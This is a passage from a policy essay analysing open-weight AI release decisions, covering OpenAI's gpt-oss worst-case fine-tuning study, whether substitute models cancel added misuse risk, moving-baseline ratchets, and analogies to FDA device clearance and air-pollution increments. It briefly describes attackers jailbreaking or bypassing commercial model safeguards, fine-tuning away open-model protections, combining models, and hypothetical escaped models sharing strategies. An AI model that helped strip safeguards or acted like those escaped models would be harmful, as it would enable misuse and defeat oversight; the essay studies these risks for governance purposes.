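METR's remaining request was for clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat, and the reasons behind them. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds set before the tests. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had set them.

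Outsiders can use the scores to judge whether gpt-oss is far ahead of Kimi K2, but they can't check whether it is below a High threshold they haven't seen. The models were also close to that threshold. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests how well models find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Much of the case that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below the High level depended on that test. One reviewer had recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because it gave a signal that the other tests did not.

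OpenAI treated a similar uncertainty more cautiously when it released GPT-5 later that August. It classified the model's reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. This kind of caution means turning on additional safeguards for a hosted model, but it might well have prevented the release of an open model, whose safeguards are so easy to remove.

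METR's task was deliberately narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The early results METR saw came from o4-mini because OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR said the approval process had not changed its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

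OpenAI did not ask METR to consider an actor with more resources than the imagined attacker. This omission is particularly important for open models. A biotechnology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result. Anyone could then download the improved model, including an attacker who could not afford the retraining.

### After the release

Newer models have since surpassed every model in these tests. When the cloud company Ubicloud later studied the safety of open models, it chose DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and Moonshot has now replaced Kimi K2.6 with Kimi K3. In virology, a newer model that SecureBio tested before release outperformed every other model SecureBio had tested. The 2025 scores are still evidence about OpenAI's decision at the time, but o3 is no longer a useful upper reference, and a developer can't use these results to justify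 a new release.

Comparing models has become somewhat easier. SecureBio now publishes all its scores on a dashboard and runs the models in identical configurations, so a model with search isn't compared with one without it. It reports that the leading models have passed its human expert baselines. But running models in identical configurations doesn't show how much each would gain from malicious fine-tuning, and a developer would have to pay to fine-tune and test every rival it wanted to include.

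The August 2025 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* said that the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, drops that phrase and says instead that the results led OpenAI's researchers to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The experiments can support this claim more directly than they can support a decision to release, which also depends on the benefits and on how much risk a company will accept.

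In the August 2025 paper, OpenAI's researchers also warned that if developers of open models considered only marginal risk, a series of releases could gradually push those models to the High or Critical level "even without any clear step change improvements". They recommended considering absolute risk as well. They thought that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then require new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning and stronger defences in society.

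OpenAI's first question offers some protection against such risk creep because its limit is fixed. But a limit protects people best when they can see how close the latest model is to it, and OpenAI has not disclosed the thresholds for this limit.

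## Does an available substitute cancel the added risk?

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models matters for a release decision only if a second dangerous model adds little harm once a first is available. That is plausible when an attacker picks one model and ignores the rest, but much less plausible when a model harms people by accident, because those people weren't looking for a dangerous model.

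### Two formulas for the total risk

Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the risk that each model would pose if it were the only one available. If every attacker finds the most dangerous model and uses only that one, the others make no difference:

*total risk = the largest of r₁, r₂, …, rₙ*

If each model can instead cause harm separately, and independently of the others, the total risk is the chance that at least one of them does. This is one minus the chance that none does:

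*total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)*

Suppose every model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year:

| Number of models | Total if only the most dangerous model matters | Total if each model can cause an accident separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% |

The developer of the second model adds nothing under the first formula but 0.99 percentage points under the second formula, almost as much as the first developer did.

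The choice of formula also matters for misuse. In the invented trial, 29 volunteers in 100 succeeded with the existing open model and 30 with the new one. If people use only the better model, the release adds one success. If they try both and the attempts are independent, about 50 succeed (100 × (1 − 0.71 × 0.70)), so the release adds 21. The real increase would probably fall between these figures, since a person who fails with one model for lack of laboratory skill will often fail with the other for the same reason.

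### Three conditions for misuse

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for a company to lower its safeguards to the level of an equally capable competitor's without increasing misuse:

1. Attackers know about the competitor's model.
2. They can switch to it with little friction.
3. They gain nothing from using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. Researchers and companies have since published evidence on all three, but nearly all of it concerns hacking and fraud. Much less is known about people who might want help with biological weapons.

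### Which models attackers know about

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covers 163 discussions on cybercrime forums from January to July 2025. Legal AI products came up in 61 of them, of which 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 the open model DeepSeek and only 6 Llama. Forum users shared opinions about which models refuse least, and many thought DeepSeek was more permissive, so useful knowledge spreads. But some were looking for criminal AI tools they had only heard of. One had searched for "darkGPT" without success and had heard that the versions on Google were all scams.

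Posters who mention a model may not use it, and Dupont and colleagues caution that some may be security analysts posing as criminals. Still, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that researchers also struggled to find models without safeguards among the vast number on sites like Hugging Face.

Some misusers do find the weakly safeguarded models already available. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

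Suppose a thousand people want to carry out the dangerous task from the invented trial. An open model without effective safeguards has been online for a year, but only 200 of these people have heard of it and can run it. A famous company then releases an equally capable model, which reaches 600 of the thousand, including 150 who already had the old one. Thirty percent of people with either model succeed, compared with 4% of those with only internet search.

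| | People with a model | People with search only | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 200 | 800 | 60 + 32 = 92 |
| After the release | 650 | 350 | 195 + 14 = 209 |

The number of successes more than doubles, although a laboratory test would find no difference between the two models. The whole increase comes from the 450 people whom only the new model reaches:

*added successes = people newly reached × (success rate with a model − success rate without one)*

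Here that is 450 × 0.26, or 117. If the new model reached only people who already had the old one, the result would be zero. An uplift study can estimate the two success rates, but not the number of people newly reached, because the researchers give the model to everyone in the test group.

### How easily attackers switch

Some of the best evidence for substitution comes from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2026 it investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agent had accidentally exposed the hacker's files online. The hacker had set up several Chinese models and made limited use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools, but ran the automated attacks with DeepSeek. Unit 42 concluded that the Western companies' controls had probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive model. OpenAI confirmed it had refused some requests and disabled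 an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

The refusals seem to have sent the hacker to another model without ending the campaign, as supporters of a moving baseline would expect. However, the hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own programming interface, not on a private machine. DeepSeek could have closed the account, so the case is better evidence about permissive hosts than about open weights. The automated attacks also failed, and the break-ins that Unit 42 confirmed came from the hacker's manual work.

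Less skilled attackers seem to find switching harder. On the forums Dupont and colleagues studied, users complained that models they could run at home were far weaker than commercial ones, and many discussed how to jailbreak the commercial ones. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so this obstacle is smaller now. Setting up a model still takes some skill. One user offered $120 an hour for help finding and installing a suitable one, and others were selling such help, which makes switching easier for anyone who can pay.

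Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. The operators apparently thought this was worth the trouble even though they could have downloaded an open model.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on almost 98,000 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025. It found that cybercriminals had mostly adopted mainstream products and that safeguards were helping to prevent new kinds of harm from spreading. If every attacker could switch to a weakly safeguarded model without difficulty, safeguards on mainstream products would not have this effect. The data end before the most capable open models of 2026 came out, so the effect may be weaker today.

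Convenience can matter even when an ability is old. Hughes and colleagues distinguish harms that require someone to adapt a model from harms that a product allows "out of the box". Their example is the image generator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In early 2026 people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, which led to calls to ban the whole platform. Open image models could already produce such images, but Grok meant X users no longer had to set one up, though nobody knows how many would have done that without Grok.

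Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, call this the difference between an available model and an accessible one. Besides hardware costs, access depends on a model's interface, documentation, the languages it handles well and the skill needed to run it. They note that wider access increases both the number of people who benefit from a model and the number who might misuse it. If a developer makes its model much easier to use than existing ones, it can't assume that attackers already had an equally good substitute.

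### What attackers gain from a second model

Both formulas can underestimate the risk if two models work better together than either does alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that combinations often succeeded at harmful tasks where single models mostly failed. In the most extreme case, a pair succeeded 43% of the time, although neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. Either formula would have given a total of about 3%.

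Those models are now old, but attackers do use several at once. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker with low to medium skill who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services "in complementary roles", relying mainly on one to plan and build tools and using another for extra help inside a victim's network.

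OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports a growing number of cases in which attackers appeared to use more than one model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes one of these cases, in which the people behind a group of accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing software that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published four months later, makes the same general point.

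These cases show that attackers combine models, but not how much they gain by doing so. The attacker in the AWS case might have done nearly as well with one model. OpenAI's reports also probably make combining look more common than it is, because OpenAI can see only people who use its own products, not those who have moved entirely to an open model on a private computer.

When an attacker can combine models, the risk a new open model adds depends on how it differs from existing ones. An attacker who already combines an open model with a closed one gains little from a second open model that is equally permissive and has the same strengths. But the new model may add a lot if it is better at a step where the existing open model often fails, even if its average score is no higher. Developers could check this by testing the new model in combination with existing ones, as well as comparing it with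 them.

### Where substitution works best

An existing model substitutes best for a new one when it is as capable and convenient, and the attacker is skilled and has a single, well-defined task. For example, a professional hacker looking for a weakness in a particular program follows new releases, has suitable computers and can compare several models in an afternoon. Tse and colleagues write that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible, and for this hacker that is probably right. A second model would still give the hacker a few more chances, because it might find a weakness that the first missed.

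*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* fits this situation fairly well, because the skilled, well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined could have used Kimi K2 instead of gpt-oss for the biology tasks tested. But OpenAI's High level for biology is about help for novices, who are less likely to know which models lack safeguards or how to run them. The comparison with Kimi K2 is therefore more convincing for skilled attackers than for novices.

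Developers could make such gaps easier to see by stating which attackers they have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, argues that they often leave this unstated. He proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer that claimed its model had a substitute would then have to say which attackers could use the substitute, since a teenager with a laptop may not be able to switch models as easily as a state laboratory with a year to spare.

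### Accidents grow with the number of users

For accidents, the argument from substitutes mostly fails. An attacker whom one model refuses will look for another that complies. Someone who asks about chest pain isn't searching for the model most likely to give bad advice, and isn't any safer because a worse one exists. The harm depends on how many people use each model and how often it goes wrong:

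*expected accidents = (users of model 1 × its accident rate) + (users of model 2 × its accident rate) + …*

Suppose bad health advice from an open model seriously harms 2 in every 100,000 users a year, or 20 of its million users. Another developer then releases a model with the same rate of harm, and it attracts 3 million people who had never asked an AI about their health. The release adds 60 people a year to the number seriously harmed. If those 3 million people had already been using an equally risky model, the release would not have increased that number.

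Williams and colleagues expect the same pattern for damage to mental health and for models that assist suicide attempts. The right baseline in such cases is whatever the new users would have done otherwise. Some would have seen a doctor, and others would have followed worse advice from a website. The true increase, which could be negative, is therefore 60 minus the number of new users who would have come to serious harm anyway, and that number can't be determined by comparing the two models' accident rates.

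Accidents can also become more common after an open model's release. Tse and colleagues warn that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data are harmless. A company that adapts a model for its customers may therefore make it less safe without noticing. Products built on a flawed model may share its flaw, and a correction helps only the products whose makers adopt it.

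### Loss of control

Williams and colleagues also give the example of two models that each carry a hypothetical 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, and note that the second could double the probability. The combined probability would be exactly 1.99% if the two risks were independent, which is doubtful because developers use similar methods.

In the extreme case, a shared flaw makes both models fail together or not at all. The yearly chance of at least one failure then stays at 1%, the same as with one model, but any failure involves both models. The average is 0.02 failures a year with or without the shared flaw, so the flaw makes failures coincide without making them rarer. Two failures at once may also be worse than two in different years. Williams and colleagues worry that escaped models could exchange code and strategies or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

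Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. Williams and colleagues instead compare having two risky models with having one. The two positions are compatible, because a second risky model could add to the danger even if publishing its weights made no difference.

The risk may also grow with the number of people who run a model, because some will connect it to powerful tools and supervise it badly, and each one who does adds another chance for something to go wrong. But copies of the same model are likely to share the same flaws, so their risks are far from independent, and nobody can yet say how fast the total risk would rise.

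### When a safer model replaces a weaker one

Substitution can also reduce harm. Suppose 10 million people use an older open model that accidentally causes serious harm to 4 in every 100,000 users a year, or 400 people. A developer then releases an equally useful model with better safeguards, which harms only 1 in 100,000, and 6 million people switch to it. The old model now harms 160 people a year and the new one 60, so the total falls from 400 to 220.

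Comparing the new model with the one people were already using shows both the 60 people the new model harms and the 180 its release protects, whereas a baseline without AI would show only the 60. This is an advantage of a moving baseline. A developer would miss the protective effect if it tested only how dangerous its model becomes after malicious fine-tuning.

The benefit exists only because the new model is safer in ordinary use, so the example supports releasing a safer model but not another weakly safeguarded one. Better safeguards may also stop some casual misusers. The forum users whom Hughes and colleagues studied mostly chose mainstream products, and a person who doesn't remove a model's safeguards will still encounter its refusals.

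Attackers can keep using the old model, but if the new one is much more capable or easier to misuse after tampering, the extra misuse could outweigh the accidents it prevents. The new model also prevents accidents only if ordinary users switch to it. Companies may keep an older model because replacing it costs money or because it refuses fewer legitimate requests. If only 600,000 of the 10 million switched, the release would protect 18 people a year instead of 180. About 1.8 million new users who would otherwise have faced no such risk would be enough to cancel that benefit.

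## How a moving baseline can become a ratchet

A release that does little harm itself can still shift a moving baseline and so let another developer publish a model that would otherwise have failed the comparison. Critics of moving baselines worry that this could happen repeatedly, with the baseline shifting towards more risk each time.

### Two ways for risk to rise

Two processes could have this effect. The risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warned about can happen because each new model is a little more capable than the last. Safeguards can also weaken while capability stays the same, because developers see little point in protections that a competitor has dropped.

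Suppose one developer removes hazardous biology papers from its training data, and a competitor then publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data. The first developer may decide that filtering no longer protects anyone and skip it next time. Safeguards on open-weight models would mostly weaken through decisions like this, since attackers can already remove refusal training easily. Developers might filter less data, run fewer tests of tampered models, or publish a model they would once have kept private.

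Williams and colleagues think safeguards could fall quickly or slowly. One careless company could lead many others to lower their safeguards at about the same time. Or each company might make small reductions that look harmless separately, which Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" effect. They expect the slow decline to provoke less immediate public protest, though researchers or journalists might still notice it, particularly after a visible incident.

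Different companies' rules can also interact in ways that weaken safeguards. Under its 2025 framework, Meta considered a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release it, so it might have accepted weaker safeguards in return for large benefits. Williams and colleagues point out that competitors who compare their risks with Meta's could then lower their own safeguards, even if their models offered no such benefits.

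Someone has to track total risk to detect gradual increases in models' abilities, but excluding the least careful developer from the comparison helps more against weakening safeguards. California and New York do this for information available only from other foundation models.

### The arithmetic of small steps

A developer with a moving baseline follows a rule of this kind:

*release if Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁ ≤ d*

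Here Rₙ₋₁ is the risk before the release, Rₙ is the risk after it, and *d* is the largest addition the developer will accept. The rule limits each step but not the total. If nobody can withdraw a model and nothing else lowers the risk, *n* releases can add up to *n* times *d*:

*Rₙ ≤ R₀ + n × d*

This is the most the releases can add, and they may add much less, but the limit rises with every release. Halving *d* only doubles the number of releases it takes to reach the same level.

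Setting *d* to zero doesn't solve the problem, because no test can confirm that an increase is exactly zero. A developer that promises to release a model only if it finds no significant increase has in effect set *d* to the largest increase its tests are likely to miss. Tests as small as those run on gpt-oss can miss an increase of several points.

### What a ratchet requires

Small steps can add up without a ratchet. For a moving baseline to act as one, three things have to be true:

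1. Each release adds some risk, which either the rule permits or the tests miss.
2. The baseline doesn't come back down.
3. Later developers release models that they would have withheld if the earlier models had not been available.

The last condition is the hardest to establish. If every developer would have published anyway, the total risk rises just as fast, but the moving baseline didn't cause the rise. Companies may use the baseline only to justify a decision they have already made for commercial reasons. It would be evidence of a ratchet if a developer had been ready to hold back a model but released it after a competitor published something similar.

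Developers also don't have to use all the freedom a rule gives them. Williams and colleagues note that a company known for safety may attract customers and staff more easily, have more influence over future regulation, and suffer less damage to its reputation after an incident. A company that values these advantages might keep its safeguards after its competitors have dropped theirs.

Public weights make it likely that the baseline won't come back down, but they don't guarantee it, because the harm people can do with a model also depends on the defences they face. If *aₙ* is the risk that a release adds and *bₙ* is the risk that better defences remove before the next one, then:

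*Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ + aₙ − bₙ*

When a software company fixes a vulnerability in a program, every existing model becomes less useful for attacking that program. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines, usually take longer to build. If defences improve as fast as new models add risk, total risk stays level no matter how many models developers publish.

### Three rules for one series of releases

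Take an invented scale on which the risk is now 20 and must never go above 45, the danger line. Developers take turns publishing open models, and each release adds 3. Here are three rules they might follow:

- A moving rule permits any release that adds no more than 4.
- A fixed cap permits a release only if the total stays at or below 30.
- A moving rule with a ceiling permits a release if it adds no more than 4 and the total stays at or below 45.

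Every release passes under the moving rule alone. The eighth raises the risk to 44, and the ninth raises it to 47, past the danger line, even though the ninth developer added no more risk than the first.

The fixed cap stops the fourth release, which would have raised the risk from 29 to 32. As a result, people lose the benefits of the fourth to eighth releases, none of which would have crossed the danger line. The moving rule with a ceiling allows those five and stops the ninth.

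Suppose that just after the third release, a developer who follows none of these rules publishes a model that raises the risk by 15, from 29 to 44.

| Rule | Without the outside release | With the outside release |
|---|---|---|
| Moving rule | Every release passes; the ninth takes the risk to 47 | Every release passes; the fourth takes the risk to 47 |
| Fixed cap of 30 | 3 releases; risk stops at 29 | 3 releases; risk stops at 44 |
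| Moving rule with a ceiling of 45 | 8 releases; risk stops at 44 | 3 releases; risk stops at 44 |

With the ceiling, the careful developers lose five releases because someone else has used up the risk it allows. This gives them a reason to be resentful, and perhaps to leave the agreement. The cap had already stopped them, so they lose nothing further under it, but it no longer keeps the risk at 30. If they apply it literally, they also have to withhold a model that adds no risk, because the total is above the cap with or without that model.

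The cap looks better if the reckless outside release comes late, after the careful developers have published everything their rule allows. With the ceiling, the risk is at 44 by then, and the outside model raises it to 59. With the cap, the careful developers have made five fewer releases and the risk is at 29, so the same model raises it to 44, still below the danger line.

The outside release also changes which models can pass. Before that release, a careful developer with an equally dangerous model could not have published it under any of the rules, because it would have added 15. Afterwards, if attackers treat the two models as interchangeable, the second adds nothing and passes both versions of the moving rule. The decision now depends entirely on that assumption. If the second model adds 4, because it reaches people who would never have found the first, the risk rises to 48 while the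 developer still estimates it at 44.

A ceiling is harder to apply than a moving rule because someone has to estimate the total risk, and adding up the reported steps isn't reliable enough. If the risk starts at 20 and each release adds 3, but tests consistently measure only 2, the running total after 12 releases is 44 when the true risk is 56. Catching the error would require occasionally testing the latest model directly against the original baseline.

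Ceilings do give developers a reason to support better defences. If the risk is 44 and software companies fix enough vulnerabilities to lower it to 38, developers can publish two more models under the ceiling. Under the moving rule they gain nothing, because each new model may still add no more than 4.

### Medical devices that inherit their approval

US regulators have used a similar comparison for medical devices since Congress created the current system in 1976. The most demanding route to market, premarket approval, requires clinical data. Most devices instead go through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market through comparison with an even older device, and so on back to products that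 went on sale before 1976 without anyone having to prove they were safe.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA documents to trace one such chain, the DePuy ASR XL hip's ancestry of 95 devices over more than five decades. The FDA cleared the hip in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two years later, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed the implant replaced or repaired within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide that year.

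The chain went back to three metal hip implants from before 1976. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations so often. DePuy also drew on different predicates for different features of its hip, and no earlier device had combined those features.

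The new hip would have failed a comparison with the hips surgeons mostly used in 2008. The rules didn't require that comparison and let manufacturers choose their own predicates. The case is therefore better evidence against letting companies pick a weak comparison than against comparing with current products. An open-weight model developer that chooses its own comparison set has similar freedom.

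According to Ardaugh and colleagues, recalling a bad device did not always remove it from the baseline. A device that its manufacturer had recalled voluntarily could still serve as a predicate unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it. In 2012, the head of the FDA's device centre said the agency was legally required to approve devices that cited an eligible predicate, RAPS reported.

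### The family tree of surgical mesh

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, as far back as public records allowed. Most cited only one predicate directly, but a typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Six meshes from before 1976 had 387 descendants between them, and one of them, Mersilene, had 183.

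Manufacturers had recalled three of the ancestors because flaws in their design or materials caused serious harm. These were fewer than 1% of the devices in the network, but each had stayed on the market for three to five years, long enough for others to cite it. Of the 74 new meshes with known predicates, 12 descended from at least one of the three. Those 12 didn't necessarily have the same flaws, since a manufacturer may have copied a different feature. Zargar and Carr acknowledge that it is hard to tell how far flaws pass from one device to the next.

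Trial evidence appeared more slowly than new products. Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced 61 meshes for use in vaginal surgery to two earlier devices. They found no clinical trial evidence in the applications for any of these meshes. For the products they could check, the first randomised trial appeared a median of five years after clearance. In Zargar and Carr's network, predicates had been on the market for an average of about four and a half years when a new mesh cited them. The two studies covered different sets of meshes, but their figures suggest that a new mesh often reached patients before anyone had published a trial of the mesh it was based on.

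Small changes can also add up to a very different product, a process researchers call "predicate creep". Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, to about 50 earlier devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories. They included ordinary forceps, a gauze dissector and a positioning system that the FDA classed with operating tables. Each comparison may have been reasonable, yet the robot has little in common with a gauze dissector. This is evidence that technology can change greatly through a chain of comparisons, but not that patients ended up worse off. Lefkovich and Rothenberg write that laboratory testing controls small-scale creep well in most cases, and that researchers disagree about whether the whole process is flawed or only its use for complex and high-risk devices.

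### Do bad predicates lead to more recalls?

The most direct evidence comes from *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (*JAMA*, 2023), which examined the 156 devices that had gone through 510(k) and were subject to a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious kind of recall, for products with a high probability of causing harm or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

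Since that sample contained only recalled devices, the researchers also compared the descendants of recalled predicates with matched controls. The descendants were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). The predicate may not have caused all of this difference. Some kinds of device are more likely to fail, and a company with poor manufacturing may base its new product on its own recalled one. Matching reduces these problems but may not remove them.

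*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), in the same issue, covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. About 11% had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall by the end of 2020. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices whose predicates had none. But 94% of all applications cited no predicate with an ongoing recall, so the problem is serious only for a small group of products.

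Devices whose newest predicate had been on the market longer had slightly fewer recalls. This may be because there had been more time for an older predicate's faults to be found, or because older designs are simpler. If time is the reason, developers of open models should be cautious about comparing a new model with one released a few weeks earlier.

Supporters of the 510(k) process can point to its recall record. According to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, a device that went through 510(k) had a 0.9% chance of a Class I recall, the most serious kind, within nine years, compared with 5.8% for devices with premarket approval. This doesn't show that 510(k) is the safer process, since premarket approval is meant for the riskiest products. But the low rate for 510(k) devices does show that a chain of comparisons doesn't inevitably end in disaster.

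### How the FDA ended one chain

The history of vaginal mesh for prolapse, a condition in which pelvic organs drop out of place, offers a rare test of whether products depended on a moving baseline. The FDA first warned of serious complications in 2008, according to its timeline of actions on mesh, and in 2012 it ordered manufacturers to study their products. Heneghan and colleagues examined 119 of these orders and found that manufacturers had responded to 79 by taking the mesh off the market, and that only seven studies were recruiting patients.

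In 2016 the FDA moved these meshes into its highest risk class, so manufacturers needed premarket approval and could no longer rely on a predicate. Two companies applied for approval of the last three products. In 2019 the agency rejected the applications because the data did not give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and it ordered the companies to stop selling them. Meshes that had been sold on the basis of comparison with a predicate thus failed when the FDA assessed them directly. This is good evidence that the baseline had affected decisions, which is the hardest condition to establish when showing that a ratchet exists.

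It is weaker evidence that the baseline had done great harm. The companies had to continue following patients, and after 36 months surgery with mesh had proved about as safe and effective as surgery without it. The FDA still judged that the benefits of mesh didn't outweigh its risks, because mesh has extra risks, such as wearing through the surrounding tissue. The chain of comparisons had kept products on the market whose benefits didn't justify their extra risks, but on these results they weren't dramatically worse than surgery without mesh.

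The last order came 11 years after the first warning. The FDA could stop sales but couldn't remove mesh already implanted in patients.

### A fixed allowance for air pollution

American air-quality law deals with small additions differently. Where the air is still clean, officials establish a baseline concentration for each pollutant and limit the increase above it. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* (2015) calls the permitted increase an "increment" and the national air-quality standard a separate "ceiling". The U.S. Code's *Increments and ceilings* requires states to keep pollution within both limits.

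The size of the increment depends on the area. For sulphur dioxide, the U.S. Code's *42 USC 7473* lets the annual average rise by 2 micrograms per cubic metre in the most protected areas, known as class I, and by 20 in class II. Suppose a factory in a class II area has already added 12. A second factory that would add 9 can't be built as planned, because the total would be 21. The first factory's pollution used up most of the allowance instead of raising the baseline, so the second is refused even though it would pollute less. Under a moving rule that permitted any addition of up to 15 above the current level, officials would have had to approve both.

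In the invented series, the cap of 30 works like an increment of 10 above the starting risk of 20, and the ceiling of 45 works like the national standard. A government could apply both. But the first factories to arrive get the allowance, even if a later one would do more good, and the same would be true of AI models.

Small additions can add up even in this system. In 2010, EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* introduced "significant impact levels" for fine particles as a screening tool. If officials used such a tool to excuse every factory whose contribution was small, many factories together could exceed the increment. AI developers would face the same problem if they set a fixed limit but ignored any increase too small to be significant.

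### Where the comparisons with AI break down

Bad implants harm more people as more patients receive them, so the evidence from medical devices applies best to AI accidents. For misuse, this evidence can show how a chain of comparisons goes wrong, but not how much harm results, because some attackers would have used the older model anyway.

Engineers also usually want a new hip implant to be safer than the old one, though it may turn out better or worse. With AI, the improvement developers want can itself create danger. A model that is better at biology or programming is usually also more useful to attackers, unless its developer has removed particular knowledge. Each new generation of models is therefore more likely to add risk than a new generation of hip implants is, and small increases in risk are less likely to cancel out.

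Failures of AI models may be harder to count than failures of hip implants. Registries recorded how many patients needed a second operation, and the Australian registry noticed the high rate for DePuy's hip within months. No comparable registry links attacks to the open models that attackers ran on private computers, and the catastrophes that developers worry about most may happen without early warning.

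Unlike the FDA, which was legally required to recognise eligible predicates, AI developers can change their own safety frameworks at any time, so they don't have to accept a poor comparison. A developer can drop a reckless competitor's model from its comparison set, although the model will still be online.

The comparison with air pollution fails mainly because AI risk is harder to measure and control. Instruments can measure sulphur dioxide in micrograms, but there is no agreed unit for the risk from AI. A state can also refuse to permit a new factory on its territory or make an existing one cut its emissions, which leaves room for others. No authority controls all the developers whose models people can download, and no authority can make a published model less capable. If a foreign developer used up the whole allowance in a single release, a government could refuse the models of every developer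 it does control, but it could make room again only by improving its defences.

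## What the record of open releases shows

The FDA's treatment of vaginal mesh showed that some products had depended on a moving baseline. Nobody has run a comparable test on open-weight models. The next best evidence of a ratchet is what developers published with their models, and whether they tested or protected those models less as more alternatives became available.

### The comparisons behind each release

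Meta's first Llama models came out in 2023, before Kapoor and colleagues proposed their six steps and before the NTIA proposed its three conditions. Some developers have since published their own comparisons, but for several of the most capable open models of 2026, the best public comparisons come from government testers.

| Released | Model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemma (Google) | Larger AI systems already accessible | Negligible effect on risk |
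| June 2024 | Gemma 2 (Google) | Larger and more powerful open models | Negligible effect on risk |
| July 2024 | Llama 3, largest version (Meta) | People with only the internet | No significant advantage |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 (Google) | Larger open models | Negligible effect on risk |
| January to September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6 | No developer's test of a tampered version | – |
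| August 2025 | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open models | No substantial advance |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 (Google) | Earlier Gemma models, on harmful content | Safer than before |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed models, on hacking, by British testers | 5 months behind on short tasks |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | Closed models, on hacking, by British testers | 4 months behind on short tasks |
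| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Open and closed models, on hacking, by British and American testers | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the best closed models |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Meta's own release thresholds | Within the thresholds |

Google, Meta and OpenAI each concluded that its model added little risk. But the table can include only released models. A developer that found a large added risk and kept its model private would usually have no reason to publish the finding, so these results don't show that large added risks are rare.

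### Google's argument from larger models

Google used the comparison with available models earlier and more plainly than any other developer in the table. When it released the first Gemma models, it reasoned that people could already use larger and more capable systems, which might have included closed chatbots as well as open models. A few months later, in *Gemma 2* (2024), Google narrowed the comparison to "larger and more powerful open models" and again expected "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape". The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) repeated that sentence almost word for word.

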